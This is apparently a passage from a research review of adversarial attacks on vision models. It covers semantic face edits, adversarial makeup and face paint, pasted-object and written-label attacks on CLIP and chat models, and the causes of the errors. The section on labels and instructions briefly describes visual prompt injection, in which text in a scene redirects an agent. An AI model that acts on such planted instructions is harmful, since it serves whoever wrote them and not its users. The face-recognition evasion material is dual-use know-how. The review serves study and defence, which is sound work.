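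Much like a leaf on a sign, the makeup is a natural change that puts ordinary material in a chosen place. The evidence is also better, because the faces, makeup and cameras were all real. However, Guetta and colleagues did not test whether observers found the makeup normal. Contouring and eyeshadow might attract more attention on the ten men than on the ten women.

### Sliders for age, glasses and nose shape

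Image generators can make changes that no makeup artist could. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used generators with a slider for each attribute of a face, such as age, nose shape or hair colour. The generator G takes a photograph x and a list of slider values a, and redraws the face as x̃ = G(x, a). The attacker looks for slider values that minimise

max(0, s_y(x̃) − max_{t≠y} s_t(x̃)),

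where s_t is the classifier's score for label t and y is the correct label. The value is the correct label's lead over its closest rival, and it reaches zero when the lead is gone. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that version is already zero for every correctly labelled face.) The attack is white-box. It follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator, and adjusts the sliders instead of the pixels.

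The target was a small network that labels faces as male or female, not a face recognition system. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* reports that it was 99.7% accurate on unaltered photographs, though the paper's supplement gives 95.6%. The table shows the network's accuracy on 500 altered faces for the gradient search and for the worst of ten random slider settings, the method Engstrom and colleagues used for rotations.

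| Attributes the attacker could change | Gradient search | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Glasses, age, smile | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Glasses, age and nose shape, one generator after another | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Age, nose shape and eye shape, one generator after another | 20.0% | 93.0% |
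| Five attributes, second type of generator | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes, second type of generator | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that changing more attributes makes the attack stronger. The first six rows of their results support this: accuracy was 14% to 52% with one attribute and 1% to 3% with three. The other rows are less clear. Changing nose shape alone lowered accuracy more than changing glasses, age and nose shape in sequence, even though an attacker with all three could have left glasses and age unchanged. Running three generators in a row also blurs the image, and the search may have got stuck.

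With the second type of generator, adding a sixth slider, for eyebrows, improved the gradient search by 31 points. But ten random tries with five sliders did better than either method with six.

Joshi and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for the effect. They derived an upper limit on the error rate of a simple linear classifier when the attacker can move a picture in only k directions. The limit rises with k, so the guarantee is weaker against an attacker with more sliders. A higher limit doesn't mean that the error rate itself rises, but in a test on artificial data, a small neural network's accuracy did fall as k grew.

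These edits changed pixel values by up to 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range. Carlini and Wagner's noise attack reduced accuracy to zero when allowed to change pixels by the same amount.

### Whether it is still the same person

Joshi and colleagues assume that the altered picture shows the same person because the generator learned to change only the chosen attributes. They don't report testing this with people or a face recognition system. People tell one another apart partly by nose shape, eye shape and chubbiness, so changing these is different from recolouring a frog. A new nose and a different apparent age may also make a woman's face look like a man's. If most people would then call the face male, a male-or-female classifier that does the same has described the picture reasonably well.

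Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked systems that compare identities, which makes the problem more serious. They chose 17 attributes that they considered harmless to identity, mostly expressions and hair colours, and changed one at a time. Their method blends the generator's internal description of the original face with that of the edited one,

β ⊙ G_enc(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ G_enc(x, c_new),

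where G_enc is the first half of the generator, c and c_new are the old and new attributes, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. β has a separate value for each entry, so the attacker has far more freedom than a single hair-colour slider would give. The altered images passed for the target person on a commercial face verification service in 67.7% of cases, without any queries to the service during the search. It would be wrong to conclude that dyeing one's hair would do the same, because the hair colour was only the starting point for a much finer adjustment.

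*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) adjusts an image generator until several recognition models identify the redrawn face as the target person, then tests the picture on another model. The average success rate was 84.86%, at a threshold loose enough to accept one stranger in a hundred. The paper measures whether the picture still resembles the original with scores that compare pixels and image structure. These scores can stay high when the background, pose and lighting are unchanged, even if the face now looks like someone else's. If the face does now look like the target, a model that accepts it is not making a mistake.

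Asking people would help, but they don't judge unfamiliar faces reliably either. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports that participants sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a suspect because the hairstyle was different. Real glasses and makeup avoid this problem because everyone knows who is wearing them.

### Newer face recognition models

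Recent models still work well after many ordinary changes to a face. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for the Study of the Effects* (2025) tested social media filters on five models. Filters that warp the shape of the face did the most harm, followed by those that cover part of it. Colour changes mattered less. For AdaFace, the best of the five, the average similarity scores for matching and non-matching pairs were 12.66 standard deviations apart on unfiltered photographs. With the worst of four groups of Instagram filters, the gap was still 7.43, which leaves very little overlap between the two sets of scores.

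Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted faces and tested ten models on 1,120 photographs of 20 people. Their search varied only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, and produced one pattern for everybody. The patterns are easy to paint but do not look like everyday makeup. The table shows how accurately some of the models matched photographs of the same person.

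| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Chosen stripes | Chosen chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 62.3% | 48.7% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 82.9% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% |

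Ordinary glasses did no harm. Participants who normally wore them were recognised slightly more accurately with their glasses on, by 1.88 points on average.

FaceNet, the network that Guetta and colleagues used to design their makeup, did far worse than the others in the table. It was also one of the four models in Ahmadieh and Karimian's 2026 test, so even a recently published success rate may not show how well an attack works on recent models. Simulation also exaggerates the danger. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues had GPT-5.2 draw the chevrons onto photographs, average accuracy was 26.2%, but it was 80.2% on painted faces.

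IResNet100 is similar to the ArcFace network in the corridor test, yet it withstood bold face paint much more visible than Guetta's makeup. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Guetta and colleagues designed makeup for each person and filmed people walking past, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues used one pattern for everyone and took clear photographs in steady light. Neither Borsukiewicz and colleagues nor the filter study repeated the corridor test with everyday makeup, so the 1.22% may not hold for a newer model or a better camera. Makeup is still enough of a problem that *AIFR* (2026) proposes correcting the embeddings of faces with makeup so that they match photographs without it.

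*Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) found that digital makeup that worked well for impersonation often did much worse at dodging. The printed glasses showed the opposite pattern, probably because a classifier assigns each face only one name, while an embedding can be close enough to match both the target and the wearer.

The threshold for a match also matters. Several participants in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' study reported that they could not unlock their phones by face while wearing the paint, perhaps because phones require a very close match. A strict threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, so a street camera with a looser threshold might still recognise a painted face that fails to unlock a phone.

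## Pictures and written words placed on or beside an object

An attacker can also leave the object unchanged and add something else to the image, such as a photograph of a baseball or a paper note with a word on it. People see both and can still name the main object, but a classifier assigns a single label to the whole image, and the addition can change that label.

### A baseball on a grey whale

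In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found misleading combinations by studying the inside of InceptionV1, an older relative of Inception v3. This kind of network processes a picture in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron responds more strongly to some parts of the picture than to others, and the strength of its response is called its activation.

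The team ran a million ImageNet pictures through the network and recorded the activations at one random place in each. A program arranged these records on a flat map, with similar records close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each square, it averaged the activations and generated an image that would produce activations similar to that average. The finished map, called an activation atlas, has many regions, including ones for fur, water, fruit and printed text.

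The team then estimated how much each square supports a given label c, using

h · ∇ₕ s_c,

where h is the list of activations and s_c is the network's score for the label. The gradient shows how fast the score would rise with each activation. Comparing the results for two similar labels reveals which features the network uses to tell them apart.

In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark's side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same feature for baseballs and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Similarly, a feature for steam locomotives seemed to help the network spot a scuba diver's air tank, which distinguishes a diver from a snorkeler. Noodles supported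 "wok" over "frying pan", but pasting them into a picture of a frying pan had a weaker effect.

Carter and colleagues tested ten pasted pictures for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs. The network switched to the intended label for about two in five photographs, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for the pasted picture. That is a high rate for pictures people chose by looking at a map. However, the team tested only one network and says that many pairs of labels reveal no such weakness.

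### Searching a quarter of a million pictures

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the person looking at the map with a program. To find pictures that make a classifier label photocopiers as printers, for example, it works as follows:

1. An image generator produces ten patches. The program optimises them until pasting one anywhere on a photograph of a photocopier tends to produce the label "printer".
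2. The program passes these patches and 265,457 ordinary pictures through the classifier and records the activations just before the final layer.
3. It picks the 300 ordinary pictures whose activations are most similar to those of a generated patch. It skips any picture for which "printer" is already among the classifier's ten most likely labels, since pasting in an actual printer would prove little.
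4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions in 50 photographs of photocopiers, and keeps the ten that most raise the classifier's confidence in "printer".

In this example, the search found pictures of cats. The generated patches only guide the search, so the final attack consists of ordinary photographs. The search needs access to the classifier's activations, which makes it a white-box attack.

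The program found working pictures for all nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the team knew of. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, Casper and colleagues then searched for pictures that would make the classifier switch to one of the five labels it most confused with that label. They counted a picture as successful if it produced the intended label in at least half of the photographs, after subtracting those that already had that label. A cat on a photocopier is a typical find, but only 6.9% of the 50,000 pictures the search selected succeeded. When the team instead pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the target itself, 10.4% succeeded. Even among the search's 5,000 best pictures, one for each pair of labels, only 963 succeeded.

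Unrelated labels were much harder to produce. The team tried to make the classifier label ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related things, such as a fire engine or a street sign, because a car that made such errors might miss a pedestrian. Only one of the 1,000 selected pictures worked at least half the time, although the generated patches usually did. An optimiser that controls every colour can make the classifier give almost any label, while ordinary photographs mostly change the label to a similar one. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) notes the same pattern in earlier copy-and-paste attacks, and the leaves on traffic signs also mostly made the classifier mistake one yellow warning sign for another. But 54% of the clothing pictures worked on at least one photograph, so an attacker who needs to mislead the classifier about just one scene has a better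 chance.

Casper and colleagues blame the training photographs for some of the errors. Adding a cat made the classifier label an envelope as a carton, presumably because cats like to sit in boxes, and adding a young child made it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Other errors seem to come from features that the network uses for several things, like the baseball stitching. Black and white birds made the label "killer whale" more likely, and red or orange cars did the same for "fiddler crab".

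All of these pictures are composites made with software. Someone could easily put a real cat next to a real envelope, but people don't ordinarily see a flat photograph of a bird floating over another scene.

*One Thing to Fool them All* (2021) used a real object, a printed patch that looks like an owl. ResNet-50 classified a scene with a pair of jeans as "jean" with 98% probability, and the patch as a great grey owl with 81%. When the patch was placed beside the jeans, the model classified the scene as "loggerhead", a kind of turtle, with 93% probability. This case is borderline because the patch shows a recognisable animal, but an optimiser controlled the image generator that drew it, so the error may depend on details that a photograph of an owl would lack. The same doubt applies to the flower patches in the TnT study, which also come from an image generator. They look more natural than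 the stickers on Eykholt's stop signs, but they are still printed patterns.

### An elephant in the living room

Object detectors can name several things in one picture, so adding an object should not stop them from finding the others. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) tested this by cutting a random object out of one photograph and pasting it at various positions in another. It then compared the objects the detector confidently found before and after the pasting. Ideally, the only difference would be the new object.

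In one example, a detector recognised many things in a picture of a living room but failed to detect an elephant pasted into the picture at many different positions. The pasted object could also change how the detector labelled other objects in the room, which is evidence against the assumption that a detector judges each object separately. However, a pasted elephant has unnatural edges and an implausible setting, and this kind of test cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

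### Why a written word counts as evidence

InceptionV1 has features that respond to printed text and help it recognise menus, websites and book jackets, but the meaning of the words is of little use for this. OpenAI trained its vision-language model CLIP to match pictures from the internet with their captions, and reading the words in a picture helps with that task.

During training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures with their captions and has to work out which caption belongs to which picture. For picture i, the loss is

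−log [ exp(s_ii / t) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / t) ],

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of picture i and caption j, and t is a number that controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. The loss falls when the picture's embedding moves closer to its own caption and further from the others. If a photograph shows a bakery with "bakery" over the door, reading the sign is an easy way to find the right caption. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes these models' reliance on text to captions that repeat the words in a picture instead of describing what it shows.

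In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the effects of this training inside CLIP and found neurons that respond to one idea in several forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. If a neuron responds the same way to a thing and to its name, the rest of the network cannot easily distinguish the two.

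### The apple and the iPod

The team then put wrong labels on real objects. In the best-known example, CLIP correctly identified a Granny Smith apple, but when the team attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, CLIP returned "iPod" with near certainty, according to the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest by Rohin Shah. The attack needs only a pen and paper, and the attacker only has to know that the model responds to written words.

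To measure how often written words mislead the classifier, Goh and colleagues had a program write a word at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The classifier gave a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written on it a 95.5% probability of being an iPod and a 0.2% probability of being a meerkat. It gave a picture of a chihuahua only a 17.5% probability of being a chihuahua before "pizza" was added, and an 83.7% probability of being a pizza afterward. The table shows the success rates for four other words.

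| Added text | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The text doesn't have to be the name of the label, since "trash" and "meow" only suggest it. The best word reached 97%, but the team chose words that seemed likely to work, either by examining the neurons or by trying out short ImageNet labels, so a random word would probably do worse. Writing a word eight times is more intrusive than a single note.

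In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) varied the text on individual pictures. CLIP classified an apple marked "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It also chose the label "bee" when the word was "beetle", which was not among its possible labels. Writing "bike" in small letters across a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its classification, but larger letters did change it. Words added to a crossword puzzle, which is already full of letters, had an effect only when they were much bigger than the rest. These are single examples, with no success rates.

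A correct label helps a classifier as much as a wrong one harms it. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort wrote the ten CIFAR-10 labels by hand and pasted the right one onto each test image, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. Added noise could still change CLIP's answer despite the correct label. Pasting on another copy of the label changed it back, and the last alteration usually determined the answer.

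### Whether CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod

Shah objected to saying that CLIP thinks the apple is an iPod. The model had to complete a caption with one ImageNet label, and none of the options was "an apple with a note on it". If the picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod", either answer matches part of it. In a later issue, he reported that better-worded descriptions greatly reduced the errors, which suggests that CLIP had detected the apple even when it chose "iPod".

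Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's errors to the Stroop effect in people. When the word "green" appears in red ink, people take longer to name the ink colour and make more mistakes. Unlike people, CLIP can't slow down to get the answer right, and it makes many errors.

Neither explanation solves the practical problem. A shop that uses CLIP to sort photographs of its stock will still file the apple under electronics, regardless of what the model represents internally. Better descriptions are also easier to write for someone who already knows about the note.

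### Sticky notes on 660 kinds of object

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested many more objects. Nine people photographed everyday things in homes, shops and streets, each next to one sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 objects and 206 words or short phrases. The team also made two copies of each photograph, one with the word painted over and one with the word put back in a computer font. The model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%, and a lower score means that the model chose the word more often than the object.

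The team tested 99 CLIP-type models, and the handwritten notes lowered their accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. It also tested chatbots and similar models that answer in words. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models tested.

| Model | Word painted over | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B (ViT-B/32) | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
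| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
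| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Among the CLIP-type models, size made no clear difference, but training data did. The same ViT-B/16 design scored from 68% to 92% with handwritten notes, depending on its training pictures. With one large collection, it scored 88.7%. When the collection's builders used OpenAI's CLIP to keep only the pictures that best matched their captions, the score fell to 71.2%. CLIP probably gives higher match scores to pictures that have the caption's words written in them, so models trained on the filtered collection would also tend to rely on written words.

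Larger notes misled the models more, as larger words did on the Model T. Models that divide the picture into smaller squares also tended to do worse, perhaps because they can make out the letters better.

Among the models that answer in words, those with larger language models generally did better. All the LLaVA models tested use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which classified only 34% of the photographs correctly when used by itself. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA got 85% right, so the encoder's output must still contain a good deal of information about the object. This supports Shah's view that CLIP registers the apple, although LLaVA uses a more detailed output than the single embedding that CLIP compares with captions.

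Larger models did not always do better. The 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did slightly worse than the 4-billion-parameter version.

This simple attack barely worked on the best model in the test, GPT-4o, which lost fewer than 3 points. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025. Later models may well do better, but this can't be assumed without testing them, because Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 points despite being newer than GPT-4o. The test also used only English words and one simple form of question.

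Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that text added by software is a good substitute for real handwriting. This is mostly true for CLIP-type models. Of the 359 photographs in which the handwritten word misled an average model, 341 also misled it when the word was in the computer font. But the computer font misled it in another 154, so tests with added text overstate the danger. For models that answer in words, handwriting and the computer font misled an average model in a similar number of photographs, but often in different ones. Of the 325 photographs in which the handwritten word misled the model, only 201 also misled it with the computer font.

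### More careful attacks and partial defences

A note reading "taxi" beside a clock is a crude attack because the word has nothing to do with the scene. SceneTAP, a method described in *Not What You Asked For* (2026), uses a language model to choose words that suit the scene and place them where they are most likely to mislead the target model without looking out of place to people. The method misled leading vision-language models even with text placed in real surroundings. *Not What You Asked For* examines this problem in household robots that use CLIP to find objects, where a wrong label on a container could make the robot pick up the wrong thing.

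The usual descriptions are not enough to defend a model against these notes. Westerhoff and colleagues used the standard phrases that OpenAI recommends for CLIP, and OpenAI's models still did worst. The team also gave LLaVA an image encoder that had resisted the notes better, keeping the rest of the design and training the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell.

Another approach compares CLIP's output for a picture and its mirror image. Flipping the picture hardly changes how CLIP responds to an apple, but it makes any writing on it hard to read, so a program can use the difference to separate the object from the text. This has improved accuracy by only a few percentage points.

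Ignoring all text would stop the attack but make the model less useful. A model asked what is in an unmarked jar should look at the contents, but it has to read the labels to tell identical medicine bottles apart. A good defence therefore has to assess whether writing is reliable evidence about the object, which is probably why larger language models do better.

### Labels and instructions

Written text can also serve as an instruction to a model. A label such as "iPod" affects how the model identifies an object, but an instruction on a sign or a sheet of paper can make it do a different task, even if it has recognised every object correctly. Researchers call this visual prompt injection. Westerhoff and colleagues list it among the uses of misleading text, but their benchmark measures only the effect of labels.

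The two failures need different defences. With a label, the model gives the text too much weight as evidence, and better recognition of the object can correct this. With an instruction, the model treats words in the scene as if they came from its user. Better object recognition doesn't help here, and better reading may make the model more vulnerable, because it has to understand an instruction before it can follow it. The model has to follow instructions only from those entitled to give them, and treat any other writing as part of the scene.

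CLIP can only compare pictures with descriptions, so it cannot follow an instruction. A chatbot can follow one in its answer, and a robot or software agent can act on it. GPT-4o's 97% on the sticky notes therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a sign with an instruction written on it.

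## Why ordinary changes mislead a classifier

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these errors. The training photographs may leave out the poses and settings that cause the errors. The network may rely on textures and backgrounds instead of the object's shape. It may also rely on patterns that people don't use at all. Finally, its design may make it sensitive to small movements. All four explanations could be true at once, but they predict different failures.

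### Photographs of the usual view

Most photographs show objects from the front, the right way up and in the expected room, so a network trained on them has few examples of anything else. *Objaverse* (2022), a collection of 3D models, gives the example of a television, which few people would photograph from the floor behind it.

To build the *ObjectNet* test set, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid thousands of people to photograph household objects at home. Randomly chosen instructions on each person's phone specified the room, how to turn the object and the camera angle. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet labels. On those 113, six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. Seven people asked to name the objects were right about 95% of the time.

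Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 between the best and worst backgrounds and camera angles. With only the easiest conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to its ImageNet level. Some of this is chance, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object after seeing the scores, and some rotations had only a few pictures. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) also criticizes the test for giving the classifiers whole scenes, often with several objects, instead of a crop around the right one. Clutter may account for part of the drop, but it doesn't explain why rotation matters.

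Missing examples may not be the whole problem, because adding new ones only partly fixed it. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures, eight per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. On 11 other collections, eight pictures per class had added about 37 points on average. However, the earlier layers were not retrained, so the network could only combine its existing features in new ways.

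### Texture, edges and background

Training rewards a network for correct labels, whatever it bases them on. If most cars in the training photographs are on a highway, the highway helps predict "car". Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call this kind of cue spurious and note that ordinary training does not stop a model from relying on it.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely on texture in this way. They used a program that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four convolutional networks, and counted how many answers matched the shape (n_s) and how many matched the texture (n_t). The shape share is

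n_s / (n_s + n_t).

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and classifiers on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled that cat an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

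Texture is also enough to do fairly well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches relate, had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When both networks were trained on the repainted pictures, the patch network scored only 10.0%, while the ResNet-50 scored 79.0% and its shape share rose from 22% to 81%. The texture bias therefore comes largely from the training pictures.

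Later studies have found serious faults in the test with repainted pictures. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that fading the background to white reduced ResNet-50's preference for texture in proportion. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

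The score also leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels. On average, the networks gave the shape's label for 4% of the pictures and the texture's for 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. People had trouble too, and often disagreed about which texture they saw.

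In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from pictures. They cut the pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to remove texture, and turned the pictures grey to remove colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

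| Change | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 3 × 3 pieces | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Shuffled, 6 × 6 pieces | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Texture smoothed | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour removed | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 did fairly well on images without texture but badly on images cut into small, shuffled pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which may have caused some of the errors. The same network did much better with a modern training method, and CLIP's results were very close to people's. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise found that using language in training shifted networks from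 texture towards shape.

The type of picture also matters. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on aerial and satellite images did depend heavily on texture, probably because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above.

### Patterns that people do not use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples come from "non-robust features", patterns in the training pictures that help predict the label but mean nothing to people. On this view, the network is working correctly when it uses these patterns, but an attacker can change them without changing anything a person would notice.

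In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) looked for such patterns in generated images. They asked three image generators for stop signs that lacked an essential feature, using prompts such as "blue stop sign", "square stop sign" and "stop sign with 'hello' on it". They then ran five object detectors on the pictures to check for stop signs. In a separate study, 82 people said whether they saw a stop sign in pictures from one of the generators, DeepFloyd IF.

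| Request | Detectors, DALL-E 2 | Detectors, Stable Diffusion 2 | Detectors, DeepFloyd IF | People, DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Wrong shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Wrong colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Wrong text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Painted pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

Sato and colleagues emphasise the signs with the wrong text, which detectors identified as stop signs 88% of the time and people only 7%. But a red octagon reading "hello" still has the shape and colour of a stop sign, so a detector can find it using features that people also see, while a person may answer "no" because of the word. People also scored low throughout, recognising even real photographs of stop signs only 65% of the time.

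The pictures with all four changes are better evidence. The detectors still found stop signs in 6% to 32% of them, depending on the generator. But some of these pictures may not fully match the prompt, and Sato and colleagues did not check every one. A pole beside a road could also lead a detector to report a stop sign, even if the picture contains no hidden pattern.

To test for hidden patterns more directly, Sato and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures and another on pictures processed to remove non-robust features, using a method from Ilyas's group. When all four features were wrong, the first network still labelled an average of 78% of the pictures "stop sign", and the second labelled 61%. Most of this gap came from the DALL-E 2 pictures, where the figures were 70% and 34%. For DeepFloyd IF they were 98% and 92%, so something other than non-robust features must explain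 most of those detections. The researchers say their evidence doesn't settle the cause.

They also held 11 printed pictures in front of a Tesla Model 3, and the car's display showed a stop sign for eight of them. The team had picked pictures that already scored well with the detectors, and the effect was less reliable at other distances.

### Keeping every second value

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the filter's responses should move with it. But most networks also downsample to save computation, keeping only some of the responses, such as every second one.

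Suppose a filter's responses along one row are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping the first, third and fifth gives 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same rule gives 1, 1, 1. The next layer receives completely different numbers after a movement that nobody would notice. Sampling theory predicts this whenever a signal contains detail too fine for the spacing of the samples. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss used the theory in 2018 to explain why convolutional networks are sensitive to small shifts.

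In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They moved a cropping window slightly across each picture, which removed a strip of pixels from one side and added a new strip on the other, as happens when a camera turns a little. The table shows how often an attacker who could choose the shift could change the label.

| Model | Shift of 1 pixel | Shift of up to 5 pixels |
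|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 25.9% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 10.2% | 21.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 5.7% | 12.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 30.6% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| AFC (corrected sampling) | 2.7% | 8.9% |

AFC is a convolutional network redesigned to follow sampling theory. Its low figures are good evidence that downsampling causes much of the problem, though the new strip of pixels can still change AFC's answer. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers, which cut the picture into squares before processing it, so a shift changes which pixels fall into each square.

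A changed label isn't always a new error, because the first label may have been wrong. Shifman and Weiss assigned OpenCLIP's labels by comparison with similar pictures, which may have made its labels less stable than the other models' labels.

### Photographs that nobody altered

A classifier can also fail on an ordinary photograph. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of animal and object, mostly from public websites, and ran them through two ResNet-50 networks. They discarded a photograph if the networks labelled any of ten crops correctly, or if either gave the right label a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and hand-picked clear pictures of a single subject.

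A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, a test set of unmodified photographs, whereas ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%.

ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on pictures chosen because it got them wrong, so a score near zero was inevitable and doesn't measure how often it fails on clear photographs in general. The team started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, and the filter discarded 89% of them as too easy. Of the 8,925 left, 80 went into the test set. The scores of other designs are more informative. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, scored 2.16%, so the two designs share many weaknesses.

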